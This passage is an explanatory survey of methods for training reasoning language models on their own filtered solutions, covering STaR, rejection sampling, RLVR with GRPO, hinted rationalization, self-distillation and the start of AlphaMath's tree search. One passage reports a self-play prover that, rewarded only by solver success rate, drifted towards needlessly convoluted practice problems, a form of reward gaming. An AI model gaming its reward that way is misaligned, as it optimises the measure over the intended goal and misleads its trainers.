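# Training reasoning models on their own solutions, without human or stronger-model annotations: methods and limits

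## What the method is and what people still supply

A language model can get better at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers by training on solutions it wrote itself. People supply the problems and usually a way to check the answers. The older method trains on worked solutions from human experts or a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2022 researchers were trying self-training on integer addition and grade-school word problems. By 2026 one version of it was standard practice. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this version central to recent gains in reasoning and names DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series as models that used it.

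### Sampling, fine-tuning and checking

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a solution, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the solution ends. A solution here means the written reasoning steps and the final answer; some papers say "rationale" or "chain of thought". Because each token is drawn at random, the same problem can yield different solutions on different tries, and a few may be right even when most are wrong. The method depends on this variation. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token.

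Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of texts. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, it adjusts the model $\pi$ to reduce $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes the tokens of $y$ more probable after $x$. This loss does not depend on whether $y$ is correct, so fine-tuning on bad solutions trains the model to produce bad solutions.

The simplest way to choose which solutions to train on is to use an answer key. A gold answer is the reference final answer to a problem, supplied from outside the model, and an outcome filter keeps a solution if its final answer matches. On GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, every answer is an integer, so comparing two strings is enough. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of outcome supervision with process supervision, which gives feedback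 on each reasoning step. Process supervision takes more work because a person, or a model used in place of one, has to follow the reasoning. Outcome supervision takes less work but doesn't check the steps, so it lets through false positives, which are solutions with the right final answer but wrong or missing reasoning, such as one whose two mistakes cancel out.

The usual measure of what a model can solve in repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Sixteen tries give a 56% chance of at least one correct solution when $p$ = 5%, and a 1.6% chance when $p$ = 0.1%.

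In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a result that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, supplied the correction that most researchers now use. Draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

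The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten samples and two correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%, compared with 67% from the naive formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes the samples are independent draws from the same model on the same problem.

### The loop

Nearly every method in this family runs through the same five steps.

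1. Get problems, with or without gold answers.
2. Generate several solutions to each problem with the current model.
3. Filter the solutions, or score them, by some check.
4. Train the model on the result.
5. Repeat from the second step with the newly trained model.

The model at the start, before it has learned from any of its own solutions, is the base model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes training an experimental model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A rule gave each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the gold answer and 0 if it didn't, with a further reward for correct formatting. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

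The loop comes in two main forms. Expert iteration works in separate stages, collecting a large batch of accepted solutions, fine-tuning the model on them, and then sampling again. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) updates the model after every small batch, raising the probability of solutions that an automatic check accepts, and many versions also learn from the rejected ones. R1-Zero samples 16 solutions to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Counting only the reward for correctness, if 4 of the 16 are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem about how to solve it. Expert iteration also learns nothing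 from a problem without an accepted solution, because the problem adds nothing to the training set.

### From board games to language

Expert iteration got its name from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which applied it to Hex, a board game where each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The "expert" was a slow tree search, which plays out many possible continuations before it picks a move. The "apprentice" was a fast neural network that learned to imitate the expert's choices. The search then used the network's predictions to decide which moves to explore. This made it a better expert for the next round. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the plain search, while a plain search of twice the size won only 56%. Anthony and colleagues also noted that the expert's lead over the apprentice limits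 how much the apprentice can gain in one round.

The most famous related system is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It started from random play and used no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). Its successor, AlphaZero, also applied the same cycle of search and imitation to chess and shogi. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) groups AlphaZero with expert iteration as one kind of algorithm.

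*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a language model on its own filtered solutions, an approach inspired by expert iteration. Uesato and colleagues tested several variants the same year. In their simplest variant, the "expert" is reduced to the model itself, with 96 tries at each problem and an answer key to check them against.

Two differences between training on Go and training on language still shape the field. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no comparable rules determine whether 126 is the answer to a word problem, so the check has to come from somewhere else. A language model also starts with more knowledge, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network began with no knowledge of the game.

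### What "without annotations" covers

Claims to work "without human or GPT-4 annotations" are narrower than they sound. For example, to build AlphaMath at Alibaba, Chen, Liao and colleagues (*AlphaMath Almost Zero*, 2024) took about 15,000 questions with their gold answers from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, but left out the human-written solutions. Their claim is accurate in the sense that the training set contained no worked solutions from people or GPT-4.

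But the answers came from outside, as did the Python interpreter that ran the code in the model's solutions. In the first round, the prompt also included two demonstrations from a pool of 20 prepared examples, which the model could do without only from the second round. The "almost" in the title is fair, and Chen and colleagues concede in their appendix that dependence on actual answers keeps the method from being "really from zero". They add, reasonably, that answers are far easier to find than solutions, because examination questions usually come with answers.

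The phrase also leaves out the base model's training data. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1-Zero on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematical and programming text exposed the base model to a large volume of reasoning. A model whose later training excludes GPT-4's solutions can therefore still have trained on many of them by accident. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, does not meet even the narrow standard, because it went through a stage that R1-Zero skipped: before reinforcement learning, it trained on thousands of examples in a style that human annotators had helped to set.

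"Without human or stronger-model annotations" can accurately mean only that, once the base model exists, nobody trains it on worked solutions from a person or a stronger model, though its prompt may include a few.

### A ladder of outside inputs

Below the conventional method, which supplies complete worked solutions, the alternatives form a ladder, with less coming from outside at each rung.

At the first level, people supply problems and gold answers, and the model writes the solutions. AlphaMath and R1-Zero both work this way. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming contest problems and 15,000 logic puzzles, each with an automatic way to check the result.

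Some methods need less from people, who supply problems but no answers. *TTRL* (2025) samples many solutions to each problem and rewards those whose answers match the majority answer. The majority answer serves as a pseudo-label, a model-generated answer used in place of a gold answer.

In the methods that need the least human input, the model writes even the problems, and people supply only a program or a proof checker. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model invents small programming puzzles, and a Python executor computes the correct results and grades the model's attempts.

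The ladder ranks methods by how much they take from people, not by how reliable their checks are. He and colleagues sort methods by whether the reward comes from inside the model, through its confidence or agreement with itself, or from outside it. On that scale the middle rung, majority voting, is the weak one because it only counts the model's own answers, whereas a Python executor returns the same output however confident the model is. Someone who wants to do without gold answers may therefore be better off using an external checker, the lowest rung, than majority voting, provided that the subject has such a checker. Programming and formal proof have one, but essay writing does not.

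Methods with the least outside supervision also tend to use more outside help than their label suggests. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The model wrote practice problems for itself, but its targets were 3,323 theorem statements from an existing collection. GPT-5 mini had removed statements that translation errors had made impossible to prove. GPT-4.1 mini had written 2,048 examples to teach the part of the system that grades practice problems how to format its output. None of this gave the model a proof to copy, but the filtering and the formatting examples were still help from other models.

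### Why avoid worked solutions

The most obvious reason to avoid human annotation is its cost. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first serious mistake in solutions to grade-school math problems. They dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous, which left labels for 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. That is a small dataset for arithmetic most adults can follow, and annotators for harder subjects are scarcer. Zelikman and colleagues judged it infeasible to write out reasoning by hand for every interesting kind of problem.

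Having a stronger model write the worked solutions is cheaper than having people write them. In the AlphaMath comparison, the competing fine-tuned models that used GPT-4 trained on 16,000 to 776,000 solutions, which GPT-4 wrote alone or with people. But this approach requires a better model than the one being trained, and at the frontier, as Zhao and colleagues put it, "there's no stronger model to distill from".

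DeepSeek's researchers suspected that training a model to imitate human solutions limits what it explores, because those solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that lead to an answer. An intermediate version of R1, trained on examples in a human conversational style, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the small size of the example set, so it is only weak evidence against imitating human solutions.

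These reasons justify giving up different kinds of supervision. Cost and the lack of a teacher model justify giving up worked solutions, but neither justifies giving up answer keys in school and competition mathematics. The case for giving up answer keys too rests on another point from He and colleagues, that reliable answers become hard to get at any price as models reach or pass human expertise in a field.

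### Two questions about the loop

How far the method can go depends first on the base model, because a filter can only keep solutions that the model samples. Chen and colleagues began from the hypothesis that a well-trained base model already holds the mathematics it needs and lacks only the right stimulus, and *DeepSeek-R1* likewise credits its success to potential already present in the base model. If they are right, the loop mostly brings out existing ability. AlphaGo Zero, an apparent counterexample, could build everything from random play because one side wins every game of Go, so even random moves give a signal about what works. Random text will never solve an olympiad problem, and a model that fails on all of its tries gets no such signal. The first open question is how much the loop can add beyond what the base model can already reach.

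The loop can also strengthen the model's own errors. Suppose 60% of a model's samples on some problem give 12 and 30% give the correct answer, 15. A majority vote rewards 12, so training makes 12 more common and the next vote more lopsided. Probability moves towards answers the model already prefers, right or wrong, which He and colleagues call sharpening. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only measures the wrong preference more exactly. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate error from drawing too few samples from error in the model's settled majority. They conclude that the second kind generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

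Gold answers block this route, but solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning still enter the training set. Even a checker that can't be fooled doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. Bailey and colleagues found that when the reward for new problems depended only on the solver's success rate, the model increasingly produced needlessly convoluted problems that did little to help it prove the target theorems.

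## Sampling solutions and keeping those with the right answer

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the simplest version of the loop, and most later methods change one part of it. Zelikman and colleagues ran it on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that was very weak at mathematics. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems.

### STaR line by line

1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each problem. The model continues the pattern, so it writes out reasoning before its answer. This is few-shot prompting, and the examples are the only human-written reasoning in the procedure.
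2. Generate one solution per problem, taking the most probable token at every position instead of drawing at random (greedy decoding).
3. Keep the solution if its final answer matches the gold answer.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on the solutions that passed.
5. Return to the first step with the newly trained model as the writer, and stop when accuracy levels off.

The latest model writes the next batch of solutions, but step 4 restarts training from the original base model. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training problems. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) later compared restarting with continuing from the latest model, using programming problems and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Both gave similar accuracy on the kind of problem the model had trained on, but restarting gave clearly better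 results on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training set.

STaR looks like simple imitation, but it approximates a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. Write $p_M(r, y \mid x)$ for the probability that model $M$ answers problem $x$ with reasoning $r$ and final answer $y$. The expected number of correct answers over the whole dataset is

$$J = \sum_i \sum_{r,\,y} p_M(r, y \mid x_i)\, R_i(y)$$

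where the inner sum runs over all possible solutions, and $R_i(y)$ is 1 if $y$ is the gold answer to problem $i$ and 0 otherwise. Because $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \sum_{r,\,y} p_M(r, y \mid x_i)\, R_i(y)\, \nabla \log p_M(r, y \mid x_i)$$

Sampling at random from the model weights each solution by $p_M$, and the factor $R_i(y)$ removes the wrong ones, as the outcome filter does. For a correct solution, $\nabla \log p_M$ is the direction that ordinary fine-tuning follows. Sampling, filtering and taking one small training step would therefore follow an estimate of the direction in which expected accuracy rises fastest. Zelikman and colleagues point out two ways in which STaR differs from this procedure. It uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases which solutions are found, and it takes many training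 steps on the same batch. STaR also restarts from the base model, whereas the formula requires samples from the model being trained.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the full method brought GPT-J to 72.5%. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and GPT-J fine-tuned the same way scored 60.0%. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, where the model writes out its working digit by digit, GPT-J began below 1% on two-digit sums and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% after training on 10,000 sums without working. GPT-J scored much lower on GSM8K, where filtering alone brought it to 10.1%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone. Only a quarter of the GSM8K training problems contributed a solution.

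The CommonsenseQA result needs some caution because a random guess on a five-choice question is right one time in five, so solutions with faulty reasoning easily pass the filter. STaR's advantage over training on answers alone also did not appear on a different base model, Llama 2 7B. *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ran STaR on it as a baseline and reported 63.6% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 76.6% for fine-tuning on answers alone. On multi-step arithmetic word problems, STaR reached 72.8% and answer-only fine-tuning 11.7%. Written reasoning seems to matter most where the answer takes several steps to reach.

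### From one sample to a hundred

STaR tries each problem once per round. Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing several random samples instead, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, but this made the models worse. More of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and on addition problems the written working turned into nonsense.

Other researchers soon got good results from this change. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 solutions to every GSM8K training problem at temperature 0.7. They dropped those with wrong answers, checked the arithmetic in the rest with Python, and fine-tuned on what remained. This method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Sampling most likely helped here and hurt GPT-J because the model that wrote these solutions could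 already solve about a third of such problems. It could do so because Yuan and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which also stayed in the final training set. RFT is therefore good evidence about the value of drawing many samples, but it still relies on human solutions.

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses no solutions written by humans or stronger models, apart from the worked examples in the prompt. They sampled 32 solutions per problem on MATH and 64 on APPS, a collection of programming problems whose test cases serve as the answer key, and trained the PaLM 2 base model on those that passed. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a general method for learning from data that is partly missing. Here the missing part is the reasoning that connects a problem to its known answer. The method alternates between filling in that reasoning with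 samples from the current model, weighted by their reward, and fitting the model to the completed data. When the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, this amounts to fine-tuning on the correct solutions.

ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for a larger one. The human-written training set has one solution per problem, so Singh and colleagues checked whether the gain came only from having more. For about 5,000 questions, they compared training on one randomly chosen model-written solution per question with training on the human-written one. The model-written solutions still produced the better model. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

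Several rounds also did better than one big round. Tripling the number of samples in a single round gave 40.3% on MATH, while the second and third ordinary rounds gave 41.0% and 41.9%. The difference is small but makes sense, since a better model can solve problems the base model would miss even with three times as many tries.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Sampling more solutions per problem yields correct solutions to more problems, but unevenly across difficulty levels. Suppose a training set has 1,000 problems in four difficulty bands of 250, and the model's probability $p$ of solving a problem on each try is 0.9, 0.3, 0.02 or 0, depending on the band. If the model writes eight solutions to each problem, the probability that at least one is correct is $1-(1-p)^8$, and the expected number of correct solutions per band is $250 \times 8 \times p$.

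| Success rate per try | At least one correct in eight | Correct solutions expected | Share of training set | Share if each problem may supply only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 1,800 | 74% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 600 | 25% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 40 | 2% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a limit, three quarters of the training set consists of solutions to problems that the model already solves nine times in ten. In the third band, only about 37 of the 250 problems yield a correct solution. With 100 samples per problem, 87% of them would. But each band's share of the training set would stay the same, because the number of correct solutions would grow in the same proportion in every band.

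Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem to stop easy problems from dominating the training set and to reduce overfitting on them. With this cap and 100 samples per problem, the third band in the example would supply about 9% of the training set, but no cap would help the last band. When Singh and colleagues sorted MATH questions by the base model's success rate, the gains were largest on questions it had solved 25% to 75% of the time and smaller on easier and harder ones.

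Many of a model's correct solutions can be duplicates. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, LLaMA-7B wrote an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones. They treated two solutions as the same if they contained the same equations in the same order, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different. Removing duplicates improved accuracy on three of four models and shortened training. The number of distinct solutions predicted the gain much better than the total number of correct ones. The largest model they tested, with 33 billion parameters, wrote 88.7 correct solutions per question but only 2.78 distinct ones, and RFT barely changed its accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues think this model overfitted when it was trained on the human solutions, nearly memorising the questions, and so kept producing the same route to the answer.

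The tilt towards easy problems is built into the objective, whatever the sampling budget. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. STaR climbs the gradient of $P$, and $\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$, so a problem with a success rate of 0.02 gets a fiftieth of the weight that it would get if the model climbed $\log P$. TRICE, a method from Google researchers, does climb $\log P$. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the reasoning $z$ as a hidden variable and maximise, for each problem,

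$$\log P = \log \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Its gradient is the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ over the reasoning that leads to the right answer. Nobody can list all such reasoning, so TRICE keeps one correct solution per problem in memory. At each step the model writes a new one. If it is correct, it replaces the old one, and if not, the model trains on the old one again. At a success rate of 0.02 a fresh solution arrives about once in 50 tries, and the remembered one fills in meanwhile, so the problem keeps its place in training.

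TRICE also learns from wrong solutions, which STaR throws away. It makes them less likely, weighting each by the model's average success rate, so a wrong solution counts for more as wrong solutions become rarer. Phan and colleagues found that TRICE usually improved accuracy more than STaR did, and that it outperformed fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

### Group-relative advantages

RLVR takes up both of those ideas, the reweighting and the use of failures, in a simpler form. R1-Zero's way of weighting each solution against the others in its group belongs to an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ in a group of $G$ solutions, the weight of solution $i$, called its advantage, is

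$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in a solution shares the same advantage, which is larger in magnitude for solutions with the rarer outcome in the group. If one solution in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

When a group's solutions are all correct or all wrong, GRPO gives the model no signal to prefer one over another, because every reward equals the group's mean. Under an outcome filter, by contrast, a problem that the model solves eight times out of eight supplies eight training examples. In the four-band example, 43% of the groups in the easiest band would be all correct and 85% of those in the third band all wrong. About 415 of the 1,000 groups would contain both correct and wrong solutions, and more than half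 of these would come from the band with a success rate of 0.3. GRPO therefore shifts training towards problems of middling difficulty without any cap.

R1-Zero also removed the last human reasoning from the procedure, the worked examples in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a prompt that only instructs the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. DeepSeek sampled solutions at temperature 1 and limited them to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it doubled the limit and accuracy jumped. Solutions grew longer throughout training, and at one point the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it went back over its own steps, which nobody had trained it to do. A majority vote over 16 samples raised its AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

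Groups with no signal waste more samples as training succeeds, because the model gets more problems right on every attempt. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a fix called dynamic sampling, which draws more problems than the batch needs, discards those that the model solved always or never, and continues until the batch is full. Added last in a series of changes to training the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the series. Hard problems can require many samples. If the software keeps sampling one problem until it has both a success and a failure, the expected number of samples is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate, according to a derivation in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is about 4 samples at a success rate of 0.3, 10 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.02,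 and at a success rate of zero the sampling would never end.

*DAPO* also identifies an obstacle for rare solutions. In GRPO, one update can typically raise a token's probability to at most 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. Raising the limit to 1.28 times kept the model's solutions more varied and added 2 points.

### Showing the model the answer

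In the fourth band, the model's success rate is zero. This is an idealisation, since a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, but for many hard problems no practical number of samples will include a correct solution. One response is to give the model easier problems that lead up to the hard one. STaR instead gave the model the correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR ever gives a model abilities that the base model lacked.

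For each problem the model gets wrong, the software puts the correct answer into the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues called this technique rationalization. One CommonsenseQA question asks where people put their grapes just before checking out. The hinted prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout. If the solution ends in the right answer, the software deletes the hint and adds the solution to the training set, as if the model had found it unaided. The model thus samples its reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x, y)$ instead of $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the problem and $y$ is the correct answer, and good reasoning may be much easier to find this way.

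Hints helped more on some tasks than on others. After a single round with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32%. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it had to master each length before making progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, hinted solutions covered another 8.5% of the training questions, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K they covered only another 0.5%, and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, because knowing the final answer is not enough for a weak model to write several correct steps in a row.

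In rationalization, the model already has the answer, so it can write any plausible reasoning, state the answer, and pass the outcome filter. Singh and colleagues tried rationalization in early experiments but dropped it because false positive solutions, which reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, increased substantially.

Two groups tried to keep the hint while reducing the damage it caused. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write reasoning for a given answer, then prompted it afresh with only the question and that reasoning. They kept the reasoning if the model then gave the gold answer. They also did this with deliberately wrong answers, to collect bad reasoning for training a model that scores solutions. The complete system reached 18.9% on GSM8K, compared with 17.3% for STaR. The check is weaker than it sounds, because reasoning that simply states the answer will lead the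 model back to it, and their other filters required the correct answer to appear in the text.

*ReGenesis* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses the gold answer more carefully. The model writes a plan, then a solution that follows it. If all 25 attempts at a problem fail, ReGenesis gives the model the gold answer for planning but not for writing the solution, so the model still has to reach the answer by its own steps. This raised the share of training problems with at least one accepted solution from 96.2% to 99.4%, averaged over five datasets. On six tasks of kinds not used in training, earlier methods such as STaR lowered accuracy by about 4.6%, while ReGenesis raised it by about 6.1%. Hints can explain little of that difference because so few problems needed them. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the variety of general strategies they put into the plans.

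### The same model as teacher and student

In 2026 the idea returned as self-distillation. Distillation normally means training a small model to match the token probabilities of a larger one. In self-distillation, both are the same model with different prompts. The "student" sees only the problem, while the "teacher" also sees a solution or other help that won't be available at test time.

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) is the clearest example. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, have the student write an attempt $\hat y$ at problem $x$. The teacher, with a reference solution $y^\star$ in its prompt, writes nothing. The software runs it over the student's attempt and records, at each position, which next tokens it considers likely. Training then reduces

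$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, \hat y_{<n}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

where $\hat y_{<n}$ is the attempt up to position $n$ and $D$ measures how far the teacher's probabilities lie from the student's. Only the student changes, while the teacher stays fixed at the initial model. In rationalization the hinted model writes the text and the unhinted one learns to copy it. In OPSD the text is the student's own, and it carries a training signal at every token even when the final answer is wrong. All-wrong groups are no longer useless.

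Zhao and colleagues reported that OPSD matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics with far less sampling. OPSD used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD raised the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from an average of 37.1% on three competitions to 43.4% at its best, while GRPO raised it only to 37.7%. More than half of the batches in the GRPO run soon produced no gradient. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best scores were much closer, at 64.8% with OPSD and 64.0% with GRPO. However, a more powerful model had written the reference solutions, so the experiment is not strictly an example of training on a model's own solutions.

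Those solutions may not have mattered. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the training with the reference solution removed from the teacher's prompt, and again with the solution to a different problem in its place. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% with the right solution, 65.3% with none and 65.1% with the unrelated one, up from 63.1% before training. The thinking setting did matter. Qwen3 models can run with or without a long stretch of "thinking" before the answer, and Zhao and colleagues had turned it on for the teacher and off for the student. When thinking was also off at test time, training with a thinking teacher raised the average from 19.3% to 33.1% with the right solution in the teacher's prompt, and to 44.6% with no solution. The gain in that mode was real, but it came from the student learning to think at length in a mode meant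 for short answers, not from learning from the solution.

The variant closest to pure self-training is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced by Hübotter and colleagues in 2026. Its teacher receives one of the model's own correct solutions to the same problem and, for programs, error messages from the failed tests. This extra information can help when the range of tasks is narrow. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and SDPO raised accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. SDPO also learned faster than GRPO at first in most of the science subjects. But training with SDPO on any one of the four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly.

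A simpler explanation for SDPO's reported success in programming is that the original evaluation used the same problems for training and testing, and only some of the test cases were new. When Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into separate halves, GRPO improved three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points on the unseen half, while SDPO lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

Training a model on solutions it wrote with a correct solution in the prompt can severely damage its mathematical reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 100 hard problems. Its unaided solutions averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". With a full correct solution in the prompt, the averages fell to 1,873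 tokens and 8.8 such expressions, and accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct solutions of each kind. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided solutions, and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones.

Every solution in both sets was correct, so an outcome filter could not have distinguished the two sets. The guided solutions contain no doubt or checking because the model that wrote them needed neither. A model that learns to write this way cannot recover from a mistake when it has no guidance. SDPO had the same effect more gradually. It lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

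Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by running GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. The model again wrote shorter and less accurate solutions, though the decline was smaller than under SDPO, so the loss of hedging causes part of the harm but probably not all of it. A companion paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), also reports that fine-tuning a model on 800 of its own solutions that lacked such wording lowered AIME 2024 scores. Scores fell for all four models tested, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the other three models each lost between two and four problems.

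The amount of help matters. When Kim and colleagues hid the reference solution's long reasoning and showed only the short write-up at its end, the model hedged almost as much as it did unaided. SDPO then did less harm, though the model still ended below its starting point. STaR's hint reveals even less, since it contains only the answer. The variety of problems also matters. With 128 or fewer training questions, SDPO reached high training scores quickly and with much shorter solutions, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO even on the training questions. This fits the chemistry result, since that dataset contains only six main types of question.

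The teacher may help if the student learns more than its token probabilities. In a newer method, Arib, Akter and Swapnil (2026, *Teach Yourself Where to Look*) also train the student to match the teacher's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. Across three model sizes, this scored 5.0 to 8.4 points higher than plain OPSD on competition mathematics and avoided the loss of accuracy they saw with OPSD. The method still needs a verified solution to show the teacher.

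That requirement is hard to meet for problems that the model never solves. SDPO can show the teacher one of the model's own correct solutions only if the model has produced one, and error messages help only where a program can produce them. For a mathematics problem with a gold answer but no worked solution or correct sample, the teacher can be shown only the bare answer, which STaR used in 2022.

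## Searching for solutions step by step

Sampling complete solutions wastes correct early steps, because a single wrong step near the end gets the whole solution rejected. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete sample is then correct 2.7% of the time, and five samples include a correct one 13% of the time. Now suppose the model writes five versions of the first step, a perfect judge picks a correct one if there is one, and the model repeats this for the other two steps. At least one of the five versions is right 83% of the time, so the model gets all three steps right 58% of the time while writing the same fifteen steps in total.

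A judge that picked at random would bring the figure back down to 2.7%. Step-by-step search is therefore only as good as its judge of unfinished solutions, and much of the research on it is about building that judge without paying people to mark steps. Like an outcome filter, the judge can only pick from what the model writes.

### Tree search in AlphaMath

AlphaMath, by Chen and colleagues, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero used, to written mathematics. The root of the tree is the problem, and each node below it adds one step, usually a short analysis, some Python code and the output from running it. The last step states the answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the state $s$ is the partial solution and the action $a$ is the next step, which is appended to $s$ to form the new state. A finished solution gets a reward of +1 if its answer matches the gold answer and −1 if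 it doesn't.

The tree grows through repeated simulations, each with four parts: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. In selection, the software starts at the root and moves down, choosing at each node the step with the highest score:

$$\hat Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

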